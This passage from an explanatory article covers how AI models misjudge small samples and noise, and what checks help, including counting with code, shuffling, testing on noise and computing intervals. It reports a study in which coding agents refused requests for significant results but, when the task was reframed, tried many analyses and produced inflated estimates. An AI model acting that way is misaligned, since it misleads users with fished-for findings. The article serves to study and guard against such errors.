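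On noise, the average answer was between 7 and 32 for every dataset, so the agent usually said no. But it sometimes gave a strong yes after misunderstanding statistical significance, or after trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect). The researchers found no bias towards yes on noise, but a single run could still be badly wrong.

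The paper's main result is that a positive conclusion lacked good support in six of the eleven original datasets. The agent's average answer was already no in five of those six, so the result is less serious than it sounds. The sixth, on whether smaller classes go with better school results, had an average of 56, but the agent's answers overlapped too much with those it gave on noise. The danger is that a user who ran the agent once could have received a yes for any of the eleven.

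False positives are only one way to misread a small sample. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of four made-up studies and collected 30 reports for each combination of study and prompt. One study had scores of 0.75 and 0.79 in its two conditions but only 24 cases, too few to tell a small effect from none. With a neutral prompt, the model misread this study in 1 of 30 reports. When the prompt asked for the strongest possible case that the findings were meaningful, the model misread it in all 30.

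Most of those 30 reports said the study had credibly shown no effect, rather than a positive one, when it had shown very little either way. The gardener would make the same mistake by concluding from an interval of 0.39 to 0.89 that the treatment does nothing. When told to be brutally critical, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a clear, real effect in 97% of reports. The same study with 120 cases and no effect led to almost no factual errors under any prompt, so prompts did the most harm when there was little data or the prompt encouraged doubt about a real effect.

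An AI judge graded these reports, and each percentage comes from repeated runs on one summary, so other small studies might give different figures. Balani and Panda also describe work by Asher and colleagues (2026), who gave two coding agents four published datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as misconduct. When the researchers instead presented the task as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many analyses and produced inflated estimates.

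### Which checks help?

**Counting the outcomes with code** has the clearest experimental support of all the checks, at least for the part about getting the counts right. Li and colleagues showed that correct written counts restore the proper weight. Asking a model to count without code is riskier. Three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, answering without reasoning, correctly counted the heads in a record of 64 flips only 5 to 13% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B's estimates followed the record less closely after it wrote out a count, because it then relied on its own wrong number. Li and colleagues did not test code, but a one-line program doesn't miscount. With ten results, the gardener can count by hand and type "7 successes in 10".

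The gardener should not shorten this to "70%", which leaves out the sample size. When Li and colleagues gave models a stated rate from a source of known accuracy, the three models that reasoned gave it the weight of 3 to 9 observations, and the three commercial models gave it the weight of about 1 or 2. Without a count, the reasoning had to rely on an invented rule.

The gardener can also enter the ten results in several random orders, each in a new chat. If the estimate changes by more than a few points, the model is responding to the order, and the average is a better answer than any one reply. In Chlon and colleagues' coin test, averaging over orders removed about nine tenths of the models' error. Shuffling only makes sense if the order carries no information. If the failures all came last because the seeds were going stale, shuffling would hide a real change.

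The gardener also can't use shuffling to check whether seven successes are too many for chance, because every shuffled record still has seven. Rewording the question can't check this either, though it is also worth doing. Li and colleagues' two questions have the same correct answer, but for one model they produced weights of 9 and 25 for the same summary.

**The prompt should allow "no pattern" as an answer.** This option removed most of the false rules from the answers of four of the five models that Ishikawa and colleagues tested on number series. For a small study, the gardener should offer three options: "it works", "it does nothing" and "ten pairs are too few to tell". Balani and Panda's model often confused the last two, though the case for adding the third option rests on reasoning alone. There is no sign that a general request for honesty helps. In Balani and Panda's experiment,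 a prompt that asked for complete honesty led to errors in 4 of 30 reports on the small study, compared with 1 of 30 under the neutral prompt, a difference that could easily be chance.

**Testing the model on noise** shows how often a particular prompt produces a false finding, and Rewolinski and colleagues' results support this check. The gardener can have a program generate twenty records of ten fair flips, label them as plant results, and ask the same question about each in a new chat. About three or four of the twenty will contain seven or more successes. A model that answers "it works" for each of those is treating seven in ten as proof. Twenty records give only a rough estimate. Even if the model raises no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

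For a larger dataset, shuffling only the outcome column is better. Shuffling every column, as Rewolinski and colleagues did, also breaks the links between, say, age and height, and a model might detect that the data look fake. Their results also show why one run on the real data is not enough. For eight of the eleven datasets, five to ten runs nearly always led to the same classification as a hundred, but one of the closest cases needed nearly all hundred.

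**It is better to ask for an interval and have code calculate it.** The argument for this is mostly theoretical. An interval of 0.39 to 0.89 shows that ten pairs leave the question open, which neither "yes" nor "0.67" does. The Clopper–Pearson method, which needs no prior, gives a slightly wider interval of 0.35 to 0.93. A model's stated confidence is a poor replacement for either calculation. Rewolinski and colleagues asked an AI supervisor to read each finished analysis and predict how many of a hundred repeats would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on noise. This is only indirect evidence about intervals that a model makes up, because the supervisor was predicting how stable an analysis is, not the range of a success rate.

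**It helps to choose the analysis before seeing the results.** A calculated interval is still misleading if the model picked it from several. In the experiments of He and colleagues, false findings fell from 11.1% to 6.8% when the models had to choose the analysis for each batch of data before seeing its outcomes. The models could still learn from one batch and improve their analysis of the next. The gardener can do something similar by using the first ten pairs to find ideas, such as the effect of the lower shelf, and growing new pairs to test them.

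If the model has already tried several analyses, the gardener should ask for all of them and tell the model about every treatment in the trial. Miao and colleagues propose a more formal version, in which AI agents run many reasonable analyses and the user sees what share of them produce a claim as extreme as the reported one. This may cost no more than a single analysis by hand used to, since each of their agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

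**Adding made-up results shows how far the estimate moves.** This check follows from Li and colleagues' method, although they used it to study models, not to help users. In a copy of the chat, the gardener can add sixteen imaginary pairs with four successes and ask for a new estimate, which should be close to 0.43. An answer near 0.6 means the model is giving the original ten results too much weight, and one near 0.3 means it is almost ignoring them.
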